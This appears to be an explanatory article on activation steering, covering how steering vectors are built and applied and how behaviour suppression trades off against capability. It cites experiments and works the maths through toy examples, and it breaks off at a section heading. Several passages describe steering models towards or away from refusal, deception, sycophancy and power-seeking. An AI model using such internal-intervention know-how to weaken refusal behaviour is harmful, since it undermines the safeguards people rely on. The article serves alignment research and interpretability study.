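# Activation steering of language models: suppressing unwanted behaviour while preserving capability

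## What activation steering is and what a Pareto trade-off means

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state at a chosen point in the computation while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers have used it to reduce toxic language and flattery, and to make models more or less likely to refuse requests. The added vector also affects computations unrelated to its target, so steering strongly enough to remove an unwanted behaviour often impairs the model's knowledge, reasoning or fluency. Weighing the gain against this loss means comparing options that score differently on several measures. Economists and engineers make such comparisons using the idea of Pareto efficiency.

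### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which many steering experiments use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

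Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The other part, a small neural network, works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each part as reading the vector, computing something from it and adding the result back. If h_l stands for the vector after layer l, then

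h_l = h_(l−1) + (what layer l adds)

The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. Because the stream is a sum, an engineer can add a vector to it just as the layers do. Elhage and colleagues also point out that added information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. A vector added after layer 13 therefore remains available to the following layers, and attention carries its effects to later tokens.

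### Steering as one line of arithmetic

The basic operation is

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, α is the coefficient and h' is the activation that the next layer receives. A positive α strengthens the behaviour v represents, and a negative α suppresses it. Usually, v is the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average activation on examples of its opposite.

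A toy example with three numbers instead of 4,096 shows what the coefficient α does. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0.5) and the steering vector for flattery is (1, 0.5, 0). With α = −1, the activation becomes (1, 0.5, 0.5), which removes half of its component along the flattery direction. With α = −2, it becomes (0, 0, 0.5), and none of that component remains. With α = −4, it becomes (−2, −1, 0.5), and the component is as large as it was originally but points the opposite way. The formula changes every token's activation by the same amount, regardless of how much flattery was present.

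*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a user tells Llama 2 7B that people should eat only dessert and asks for its opinion. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13 with a coefficient of 2, the model responds that this is a great idea. With a coefficient of −2, it declines to recommend the diet and explains that desserts are high in sugar, calories and fat.

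The method works to the extent that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions. Even with a good direction, researchers still have to choose the layer, token positions, operation and coefficient. An operating point is one complete set of these choices, together with the direction. Using the same vector at a different layer or strength is a different operating point and may give quite different results.

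### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt adds tokens to the input. These tokens have their own residual streams, and the model attends to them as it would to any other text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the learned numbers that determine what each layer adds to the residual stream, for every later input. Steering changes an intermediate result of the computation and leaves the input and weights unchanged, so setting α to zero restores the original model exactly.

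α can take any value, whereas a word is either in a prompt or absent from it, as Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. A steering vector also takes up no room in the model's context window. However, steering requires access to the activations, which companies that offer a model only through an interface generally do not give. Turner and colleagues also doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill, as fine-tuning can, but steering usually needs less data. Panickssery and colleagues built each vector in under five minutes on a single graphics processor. Steering can also be combined with a system prompt and fine-tuning.

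### From a pair of words to a capability budget

Some earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical optimisation that they had to repeat for each new vector. Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this search. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one activation from the other, and adds the scaled difference while the model processes a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues chose the most compelling of three completions for such demonstrations, so the examples don't show how reliably steering works. They found almost no loss on a test of factual knowledge but did not examine reasoning.

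Contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced late in 2023 and published in 2024, averages over hundreds of pairs instead of using a single pair. They steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and checked for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They concluded that steering did not significantly affect the scores, but their results can also be read less favourably. They had cut each question to two options, so guessing would give 0.50. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, removing nearly half of the margin over guessing. Subtraction, the usual way to suppress a behaviour, lowered the score for six of the seven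 behaviours. Larger coefficients also reduced the quality of the generated text, so they restricted the range.

In 2024 researchers turned to steering with features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, many of which match a recognisable concept. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, with steering factors from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its accuracy on MMLU between −5 and 5, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gave a theoretical account in which, for a small push, the wanted effect grows in proportion to the size of the push while the damage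 grows with its square.

By 2026 several groups were considering capability loss when choosing an intervention. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares many settings of activation capping, which limits how far an activation can move along a direction, by plotting harmful responses against average performance on four capability tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) limits the capability loss to one, three or five percentage points, then looks for the strongest effect within that limit.

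### Dominance and the frontier

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of available options that none of the others dominates. The scores in the following table are invented. Suppose an unsteered model shows an unwanted behaviour on 40% of test prompts and answers 70% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, and an engineer has tried five interventions on it.

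| Intervention | Prompts that still show the behaviour (%) | Accuracy (%) | Option that dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 69 | none |
| B | 18 | 67 | none |
| C | 20 | 64 | B |
| D | 8 | 58 | none |
| E | 8 | 52 | D |

B is better than C on both measures, so nobody who cares only about these two numbers has a reason to pick C, even though C leaves less of the behaviour than A and keeps more accuracy than D. E removes as much of the behaviour as D but loses six more points of accuracy, which is enough for D to dominate it. That leaves A, B and D on the frontier, together with the unsteered model, which has the highest accuracy.

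Each step along the frontier loses more accuracy for every point of unwanted behaviour removed. Going from no steering to A reduces the behaviour by ten points and accuracy by one. Going from A to B reduces the behaviour by another twelve points and accuracy by two, while going from B to D reduces them by ten and nine. If the behaviour is giving dangerous medical advice, D may be worth the lost accuracy. If it is an irritating turn of phrase in a tool that students use for revision, even A may lose too much. The frontier excludes options that could be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. The choice among the rest depends on how much harm the behaviour does and what the accuracy is needed for.

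In practice, an engineer usually wants to know how much of a behaviour they can remove for a given loss of capability. The largest loss they will accept is their capability budget, and they choose the option that removes the most behaviour within it. In the table, that option is A for a budget of one point of accuracy and B for a budget of three. It is still B for a budget of five, because the next useful option lowers accuracy by twelve points.

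The strictness of the requirement can also change how methods compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports each method's largest effect at any steering strength where fluency and adherence to the prompt both pass a threshold. The effects are measured as percentage increases. When the threshold rose from 75 to 90 on a 100-point scale, the effect of contrastive activation addition fell by 94 percentage points on a test of steering emotions. The effect of SEA, another method, did not fall, but it was already weak at the lower threshold.

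### Efficient compared with what, and on which measures

Whether an intervention is Pareto-efficient depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose the engineer now tries a rewritten system prompt, and the model still shows the behaviour on 15% of prompts but keeps its accuracy at 68%. The new prompt dominates B, so B is no longer on the frontier, even though B itself hasn't changed.

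Turner and colleagues' toxicity experiment has the same structure with real numbers. They scored continuations for toxicity and disfluency, where lower is better, and for relevance to the prompt, where higher is better. With steering, OPT, an older Meta model, scored 0.112 for toxicity, 13.8 for disfluency and 0.329 for relevance. With a prompt intended to reduce toxicity, it scored 0.200, 54.3 and 0.294, so steering dominates prompting by a wide margin. Steering does not dominate the unsteered OPT, which was more toxic at 0.134 but more fluent and more relevant. LLaMA-3, a newer model, reached a toxicity of 0.114 without steering and wrote more fluently than any version of OPT, so steering OPT loses most of its advantage for anyone free to change models.

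Prompting was a weak baseline in that test because it made OPT more toxic than leaving it alone. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering with prompting on two Google Gemma 2 models trained to follow instructions, and averages eleven kinds of side effect into one score. Some steering methods beat prompting on single capabilities, but no activation steering method dominated prompting on the combined score. This is weaker than finding that prompting dominates every steering method, because prompting and a steering method can each be better at something.

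Adding a new measure can bring a dominated option back onto the frontier, but it cannot push an efficient option off unless that option ties exactly with another on all the old measures. For example, C in the table would become a sensible choice again if it turned out to preserve arithmetic much better than B. With enough measures, almost every option is efficient and the frontier rules out very little. Averaging the measures avoids this, but the choice of weights then determines which losses count.

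Leaving out a measure carries the opposite risk. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that tests multi-step reasoning. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses GSM8K as its main measure of capability when steering sentiment, and MMLU as a secondary one. Raj left GSM8K out when choosing interventions, which had to stay within three points on MMLU and two other question-answering benchmarks. When he then tested the chosen interventions on GSM8K, accuracy had fallen by about ten points on average. He used only 64 problems, and for most individual interventions the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

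## Building a direction and choosing how to apply it

The first step in setting an operating point is to build a direction. If the direction mixes the unwanted behaviour with something useful, suppressing the behaviour also damages what is useful. Engineers obtain directions by averaging the differences between activations on contrasting examples, training a classifier, taking a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or optimising the vector numerically.

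### Contrastive pairs and the difference of means

Contrastive activation addition uses pairs of texts that differ as little as possible except in the behaviour. For their sycophancy vector, Panickssery and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions. In one of them, a committed Sikh asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. Statement A calls a life guided by Sikh scripture essential for spiritual fulfilment, and statement B calls Sikh teachings one path among several. A is the sycophantic answer. The question gives two texts, one ending in "(A)" and the other in "(B)". The engineer runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer letter, subtracts the second activation from the first, and averages over all the questions:

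v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ the letter of the sycophantic answer, yᵢ⁻ the other letter, h the activation at the chosen layer and N the number of pairs. Subtracting cancels what the two texts share, such as the topic, and averaging cancels much of what varies between questions. Engineers assign the letters at random because, if A were always the sycophantic answer, the vector would also contain the difference between the letters.

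To check whether a single answer letter can represent a behaviour such as sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B continue writing after each answer. After "(A)" it agreed with the user completely, and after "(B)" it explained that many paths lead to fulfilment. The choice of letter therefore commits the model to a position that it goes on to defend. The pairs cover only one kind of sycophancy, which is giving in to the user's stated view instead of keeping to a contrary judgement. They contain no exaggerated praise for a user's essay, for example, so an engineer who wants to suppress such praise should test for it separately or write pairs that include it.

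Pairs can also consist of full responses. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each prompt twice, once with system-prompt instructions to show the behaviour and once with instructions to show its opposite. They built each vector from 128 such pairs. A full response has no single answer letter, so they tried reading the activation in three ways: averaged over all response tokens, at the last response token, and at the last token before the response begins.

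A few hundred pairs are usually enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the cosine similarity between vectors built from small random subsets and a vector built from 500 pairs, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most behaviours, it exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Ten pairs were often enough to reach 0.95 when the prompts included an explicit instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and the activation came from the last token before the answer.

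Even when a vector is stable, other vectors may work as well. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. Two vectors for the same behaviour were sometimes almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt clearly steered better than the others. Braun and colleagues did not measure capability, but two vectors with the same effect on sycophancy could well differ in how much they damage it. Rewriting the prompt pairs is therefore an easy thing to try when a vector reduces capability too much.

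### Probes, features and learned vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates from an activation h whether the text shows the behaviour. It computes w·h + b, and learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples with and without the behaviour, which don't have to form pairs. The engineer then uses w as the direction.

The weights that classify best may differ from the direction in which the behaviour changes the activation. Suppose that sycophantic and ordinary activations differ on average by (1, 1), but the second number varies more for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 9 against 1 for the first. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier closely related to the usual logistic probe, divides each difference by that number's variance when the numbers vary independently, giving (1, 0.11). Giving the noisy number little weight improves classification, but a push along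 (1, 0.11) barely moves that number, although the behaviour changes both equally. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, logistic probes separated the two classes well even for behaviours where the difference of means left a large overlap. However, Hundia and colleagues cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the difference of means influenced a model's behaviour more than other probe directions did.

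A sparse autoencoder supplies many directions at once. It approximates an activation as

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

where fᵢ(h) is the activation of feature i, which is never negative, and dᵢ is its direction. Someone has to train the autoencoder on activations from a large body of text, separately for each model and usually for each layer. That text needs no labels. Once the autoencoder exists, a handful of examples can be enough to find features that are active on the behaviour and quiet elsewhere. The dictionary may contain no feature that matches the behaviour, or may divide it among several.

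An engineer can also learn a vector v directly by gradient descent, freezing the model's weights and repeatedly adjusting the entries of v to make wanted responses more probable and unwanted ones less so. This requires prompts that each have a wanted and an unwanted response. It also takes more memory and time than averaging activations, because every step has to trace the effect of v back through the model. However, the engineer can add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text, so that training also discourages damage to the model. Braun and colleagues mention one such method, bi-directional preference optimisation. They expect their findings on reliability to apply to it, but they tested only contrastive activation addition.

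### Adding, ablating and clamping

With a direction in hand, the engineer has to choose an operation. The main alternatives to addition are directional ablation and clamping. Directional ablation first measures how much of the direction an activation contains and then removes exactly that much:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The vector v must have length 1 here, so that the dot product v·h is the component of h along v. Clamping sets a sparse autoencoder feature to a fixed value c:

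h' = h + (c − f(h))d

The formula changes only this feature's part of the activation, so it preserves the other features and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

Take v = (1, 0, 0), and a feature with the same direction whose activation f(h) is the first number when that is positive and zero otherwise. The operations then give these results:

| Activation | Subtracting 2v | Ablation | Clamping to zero |
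|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| (0, 4, 0) | (−2, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
| (−3, 4, 0) | (−5, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 0) |

Subtraction leaves some of the behaviour in (3, 4, 0) and pushes (0, 4, 0), which contained none of it, to −2 along the direction. Ablation and clamping to zero remove all of it from (3, 4, 0) and leave (0, 4, 0) unchanged. Most text a model processes has nothing to do with flattery, so an operation that does nothing where the direction is absent disturbs far fewer computations. Ablation and clamping to zero can therefore suppress the behaviour with less loss of capability than subtraction.

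The activation (−3, 4, 0) points away from the behaviour. Ablation changes the −3 to zero, which moves the activation towards the behaviour, while clamping the feature to zero changes nothing because the feature is inactive there. How well clamping to zero works depends on how closely the feature matches the behaviour. If the feature misses half of all flattery, that half remains, and if it is also active on ordinary politeness, clamping removes some of that too. Clamping to a high value loses the advantage over ablation because it changes activations even where the feature was inactive, and strong feature steering lowered accuracy sharply in Anthropic's experiments.

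Real activations seldom have a component of exactly zero along v. Ablation changes an activation h by |v·h|, which is the length of h times the absolute cosine similarity between h and v. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√4096, or ±0.016, so if h and v were unrelated, ablation would typically change h by under 2% of its length. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in five models, activations during reasoning steps were almost at right angles to a vector for tool use. Ablating that vector should therefore barely change them directly, though it can still affect them indirectly, since each step depends on the ones before it.

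Activations aren't random, however, and a component of zero need not mean that the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations often lie far from zero. Suppose that along the refusal direction the average component is 5 when a model refuses and 2 when it complies. Ablation then moves even a normal, compliant activation from 2 to 0, where the model may rarely operate. Marshall and colleagues correct for this by moving the component to the average of the examples without the behaviour:

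h' = h − (v·h)v + (v·μ⁻)v

where μ⁻ is the mean activation of those examples. In a recurrent language model from the RWKV family, plain ablation produced a string of digits and word fragments, while the corrected version produced coherent text. An engineer can see the problem coming by computing v·μ⁻ before ablating anything. If it is far from zero, plain ablation also pushes on harmless inputs and loses much of its advantage over subtraction.

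Later layers can write an ablated direction back into the residual stream, so removing it completely requires repeating the ablation after each layer. Other refinements include trained gates, which turn steering off for inputs that do not need it, and rotations, which change an activation's direction without changing its length.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Early layers may not yet represent the behaviour, and by the late layers the model may already have used the information. When Panickssery and colleagues projected activations from Llama 2 7B onto two dimensions, refusals and non-refusals formed separate clusters at layer 10 but not at layer 9. They tried steering at every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, and found the largest effects around layer 13. A vector built at layer 13 also worked when applied at earlier layers, but its effect fell steeply from about layer 17.

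The best layer to steer differs between models. Raj selected layers 11 to 13 of 32 for Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 17 to 19 of 28 for Qwen2.5 7B. He scanned all layers at two coefficients, then tested nine coefficients at each of nine layers around the best one. He chose each layer based only on its effect on the behaviour and looked at capability afterwards. This keeps the search small, but it can miss a layer that steers slightly less well but does much less damage to capability.

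Hundia and colleagues shortened the search for a layer and coefficient with d', a measure of how far apart activations with and without the behaviour lie along the steering vector. Computing d' takes almost no extra work because the engineer has already recorded the activations. For each behaviour, a full search over 22 layers and five coefficients takes 110 test runs, while testing only the three layers with the highest d' takes 15. On multiple-choice questions, testing those three layers recovered a median of 97% of the full search's improvement, and testing only the top layer recovered 83%. In free text, testing the top three layers recovered a median of 90% to 100%, depending on where the researchers had read the activations.

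Some failures don't show up in these medians. In Gemma 2 9B, the full search raised the share of answers showing hallucination from 32% to 96%, but the three-layer search raised it only to 76%. Each multiple-choice test set had 50 questions, so one question changes a score by two percentage points. The multiple-choice runs also used only positive coefficients, which strengthen a behaviour, and the best layer for suppressing it could be different.

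Steering at the middle layer, a common default, can fail completely. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's output step to each layer's activations and measured how often the correct next word already ranked first. For factual material in Gemma 2 2B, such as capitals and arithmetic, that share was zero up to layer 15 of 26 and rose between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 22 changed "London" answers to "Paris", but steering at the middle layer did not. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, a concept's highest share at any layer predicted how well it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Billa's test requires the correct answer to be a single token, so it suits facts better than sycophancy or refusal. For refusal in a small Llama model, the middle layer worked well.

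Choosing which tokens to steer can also limit the damage. Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the user's prompt, and suggested that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might preserve more text quality for the same effect. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* follows this idea in a format where a single token in a heading largely decides whether the model calls a tool. Steering at that token controlled tool use even though tool use had no consistent direction elsewhere. The paper hypothesizes that this works because the whole decision passes through that token. Flattery can appear anywhere in a response, so it has no equivalent token to steer.

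### Expressing strength relative to the residual stream

How strong a push a given coefficient makes depends on the length of the steering vector and of the activations it is added to. Activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, so the same vector and coefficient make a stronger push at an early layer than at a late one. Panickssery and colleagues gave the vectors for all behaviours the same length but did not adjust for the layer. They compared layers at a constant coefficient, and acknowledge that this may have skewed their choice of layer.

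Raj divides the length of the push by the typical length of an activation:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. If r is 50 and ‖v‖ is 5, a coefficient of 2 gives η = 0.2. At a later layer where r is 100, the same vector needs a coefficient of 4 for the same relative strength. Raj used η = 0.2 to compare the effects of steering at different depths in four models.

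On the same scale, the relative strength of ablation is the absolute cosine similarity between h and v. If this is 0.05 for typical harmless text, ablation changes the activations on that text a quarter as much as addition with η = 0.2. Matching relative strength makes a coefficient from one model a reasonable starting point for another, but it does not guarantee equal damage, because later layers respond more to some directions than to others.

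### Testing whether a behaviour has a usable direction

The difference of means always produces a vector, even for two groups of random texts, so having a vector does not guarantee control over the behaviour. The degree of control varies enormously between behaviours.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour as that answer's raw score minus the other's. They repeated this at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, whose slope is the steerability. A steep positive slope means the vector works, a slope near zero means it has no effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect. Some behaviours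 had a typical slope near zero, and in several datasets almost half the questions had a negative slope.

Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 36 datasets. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering meant to suppress a behaviour can therefore strengthen it on many inputs even when the average improves.

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, so the differences must arise in how later layers respond. This is partly because the vector captures more than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters in their data, yet steering towards corrigibility, the acceptance of correction by humans, worked better when the matching answer was B, and steering towards self-awareness worked better when it was A. The behaviour may also lack a single direction. *Curveball Steering* (2026)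 maps the best local direction for eight concepts and finds that it changes across regions of activation space, most clearly for behaviours such as corrigibility and power-seeking. A fixed vector would then suit some inputs better than others.

Two quantities give an early warning, and both use only the activations that went into the vector. One is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. If the pairs disagree about the direction, the average is low. The other is d'. The engineer projects every activation onto the steering vector and computes

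d' = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s⁺² + s⁻²))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the examples with and without the behaviour, and s⁺ and s⁻ are their standard deviations. If the means lie at 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d' is 4. With standard deviations of 2, it is 1. For bell-shaped distributions, about 2% of the examples lie on the wrong side of the midpoint in the first case and about 31% in the second.

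Across the 36 datasets, when either quantity was higher, steering tended to have larger effects and move fewer inputs in the wrong direction. This evidence comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. Hundia and colleagues also tried to use the position of an input's activation along the vector to predict whether steering would succeed on that input. This worked for multiple-choice questions when d' was high, but not consistently in free text, so a good d' for a behaviour does not guarantee that steering will succeed on a given response.

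A promising vector should have a larger effect than meaningless ones. Without this comparison, an engineer may mistake the effect of a general disturbance for control over the behaviour. Raj compared 109 interventions with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built from pairs with shuffled labels. On average, the real vectors changed the probability of the target answer by 0.124 in the intended direction, while the random and shuffled vectors changed it by almost nothing.

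Multiple-choice tests can understate or overstate how well a vector controls free text, so the final test should use free text and try both adding and subtracting the vector. In Llama 2 7B, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.69 without steering. It fell to 0.54 when Panickssery and colleagues subtracted the sycophancy vector, but it also fell, to 0.62, when they added it. In free text, the same vector changed sycophancy in the intended direction both times. GPT-4's average rating on a ten-point scale was 0.26 with subtraction, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with addition. Raj found the reverse problem with hallucination. His vectors controlled the multiple-choice answers, but in free text the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a four-point scale whether he added or subtracted them. Subtracting such a vector to make a model more truthful would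 therefore have had no benefit, or made it slightly less truthful.

### Fifty behaviours in one model

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) made the broadest comparison of behaviours in free text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, stock characters such as pirates, public figures, and styles such as writing in capital letters. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged its opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each with 20 questions. This gave 200 examples, from which they computed a difference of means at layer 15. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance. As a baseline, they told the same model to play the part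 instead of steering it.

| Category | Trait score with steering | Trait score with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. The gap of almost 38 points for public figures supports this, but the leads of two or three points in the first two categories are too small to be strong evidence. With steering, relevance averaged 44.0 and coherence 49.3, compared with about 80 and about 88 with prompting. These averages cover all trials, probably including some with coefficients far beyond the useful range. As the coefficient increased, the trait score rose to a peak at low or moderate coefficients and then fell, while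 coherence and relevance declined throughout.

All 50 vectors strengthened a behaviour. The results therefore show which behaviours a single direction can induce in this model, but whether subtracting the same vector suppresses them needs a separate test.

Bas and Novak also found that separation did not predict success. Over the 50 behaviours, its correlation with the trait score was −0.045. This does not necessarily contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, and neither version, unlike d', accounts for the spread within each group. They also compared separation with the final trait score instead of the change that steering produced, so a behaviour that the model shows without steering would count as a success.

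The amount of data mattered more in their experiments. For a vegan persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the coefficient rose. Steering improved as the dataset grew, even though the raw difference between the two groups shrank. Averaging probably explains this. A vector from ten pairs contains much random variation, which pushes the model in directions unrelated to the behaviour. With 100 pairs, the random part is about a third as large, so a larger share of the vector steers the behaviour itself.

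## Why a stronger push costs capability

A steering vector changes behaviour by changing the model's scores for the next token. Each token's score is the dot product of the last layer's activation with a fixed vector for that token. When the model converts scores to probabilities, raising one token's score by d relative to another's multiplies its odds against that token by e^d. A push at an earlier layer changes the final activation and therefore the scores of all tokens, including those that express the behaviour and those that give right or wrong answers to questions about law or genetics. Wolf and colleagues derive both the improvement in behaviour and the loss of capability from these changes in score.

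### A lower bound on alignment

In their theory each steering vector has length 1, so the coefficient, which they write as r, is also the length of the push at each steered layer. An answer counts +1 if it is aligned and −1 if it is misaligned. Alignment B is the average of these values, and B₀ is its value without steering. A model that gives an aligned answer 25% of the time has B₀ = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The first theorem is

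B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse, so the right-hand side equals B₀ at r = 0. The constant λ is the length of the change in the final activation when r = 1. The margin Δ is the smallest amount by which a change of length 1 in the final activation raises any aligned answer's score relative to any misaligned answer's.

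The theorem assumes that the change in the final activation grows in proportion to r, which Wolf and colleagues expect only for small pushes, and that this change separates every aligned answer from every misaligned one. They also prove a weaker version that allows some misclassified answers, provided that the model rarely gives them and r is not too large.

In the proof, a push of strength r raises each aligned answer's score by at least Δλr relative to each misaligned one, so the odds of a misaligned answer shrink by a factor of at least e^(Δλr). With B₀ = −0.5, these odds start at 3 to 1. If Δλ = 0.5, a push of r = 2 reduces them to 3/e, or about 1.1 to 1, which corresponds to an alignment of −0.05. The theorem as printed gives 0.42 for the same push, because it has Δλ inside the tanh where the proof ends with Δλ/2. Correcting this doesn't change the curve's shape, but reaching a given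 alignment takes twice the strength that the printed formula implies.

Near r = 0, the bound is roughly linear, with a slope proportional to 1 − B₀². This factor is 0.75 for B₀ = −0.5, but only 0.04 for a model that misbehaves 99% of the time. For such a model, the bound guarantees almost no improvement from a weak push, and the curve becomes steep only at larger r.

### An upper bound on correct answers

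The second theorem concerns a question unrelated to the behaviour. P(r) is the probability that the steered model answers it correctly, and P₀ is that probability without steering. Wolf and colleagues assume that the push changes the scores of the plausible answers at random, each by λr times a random number with standard deviation σ. They assume this only for the T most probable tokens, which together hold all but a small share ε of the probability. Then

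P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a(1 − ε) · (1 + ½(λσβ)²r²)]

The constants a and β come from the proof. Steering multiplies the odds of each wrong answer against the correct one by e^(λr(Xᵢ − X_c)), where Xᵢ and X_c are the random numbers for the two answers. The proof groups the wrong answers by whether they gain or lose on the correct one, then replaces the exponents in each group with their average. This cannot increase the total because the exponential function curves upwards. As r grows, one group's term grows and the other's shrinks, but their sum is at least 1 + ½(λσβ)²r². β is the average distance, in units of σ, between the correct answer and the answers in the closer group. a is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' probability, so it cannot exceed 0.5.

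The argument fails if one group is empty, which happens when the correct answer receives the largest or smallest push of all T tokens. The probability of that is 2/T, or one in five for ten tokens.

The following table uses B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 0.5, P₀ = 0.9, λσβ = 0.5, a = 0.5 and ε = 0.1.

| Strength r | Alignment at least (theorem as printed) | Alignment at least (constant from the proof) | Probability of a correct answer at most |
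|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.952 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.29 | 0.947 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.930 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.870 |

The bound on correct answers is 0.6 percentage points below its starting value at r = 1, 2.2 points below at r = 2 and 8.3 points below at r = 4, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the drop.

### Why the upper bound cannot show that a weak push is cheap

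In the table, the unsteered model answers correctly with probability 0.90, but the bound starts at 0.952 and stays above 0.90 until r is about 3.1. At r = 1 or 2, the theorem is therefore consistent with no loss at all or with a fall to 0.10, because an upper bound does not limit how low the true value can go. For a harder question with P₀ = 0.5, the bound starts at 0.69. Wolf and colleagues point out that the bound is close to the true value only when P₀ is near 1. Even an exact match at r = 0 would not guarantee a small loss at slightly larger r.

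A quadratic loss is still plausible. Suppose a model answers two questions, and on each it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a single wrong answer 0.1. A push of strength r raises the correct answer's relative score by 0.5r on the first question and lowers it by 0.5r on the second. At r = 1, the probabilities of a correct answer are 0.937 and 0.845, and their average has fallen by 0.009. At r = 2, they are 0.961 and 0.768, and the average has fallen by 0.036, four times as much. The change on each question is roughly linear at first, but the linear parts cancel in the average, leaving a loss that grows with the square of r.

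If the model usually gets both questions wrong, the remainder has the opposite sign, and the same random changes raise its average score towards chance. The damage is therefore easier to see on tasks the model normally does well.

### What Wolf and colleagues measured

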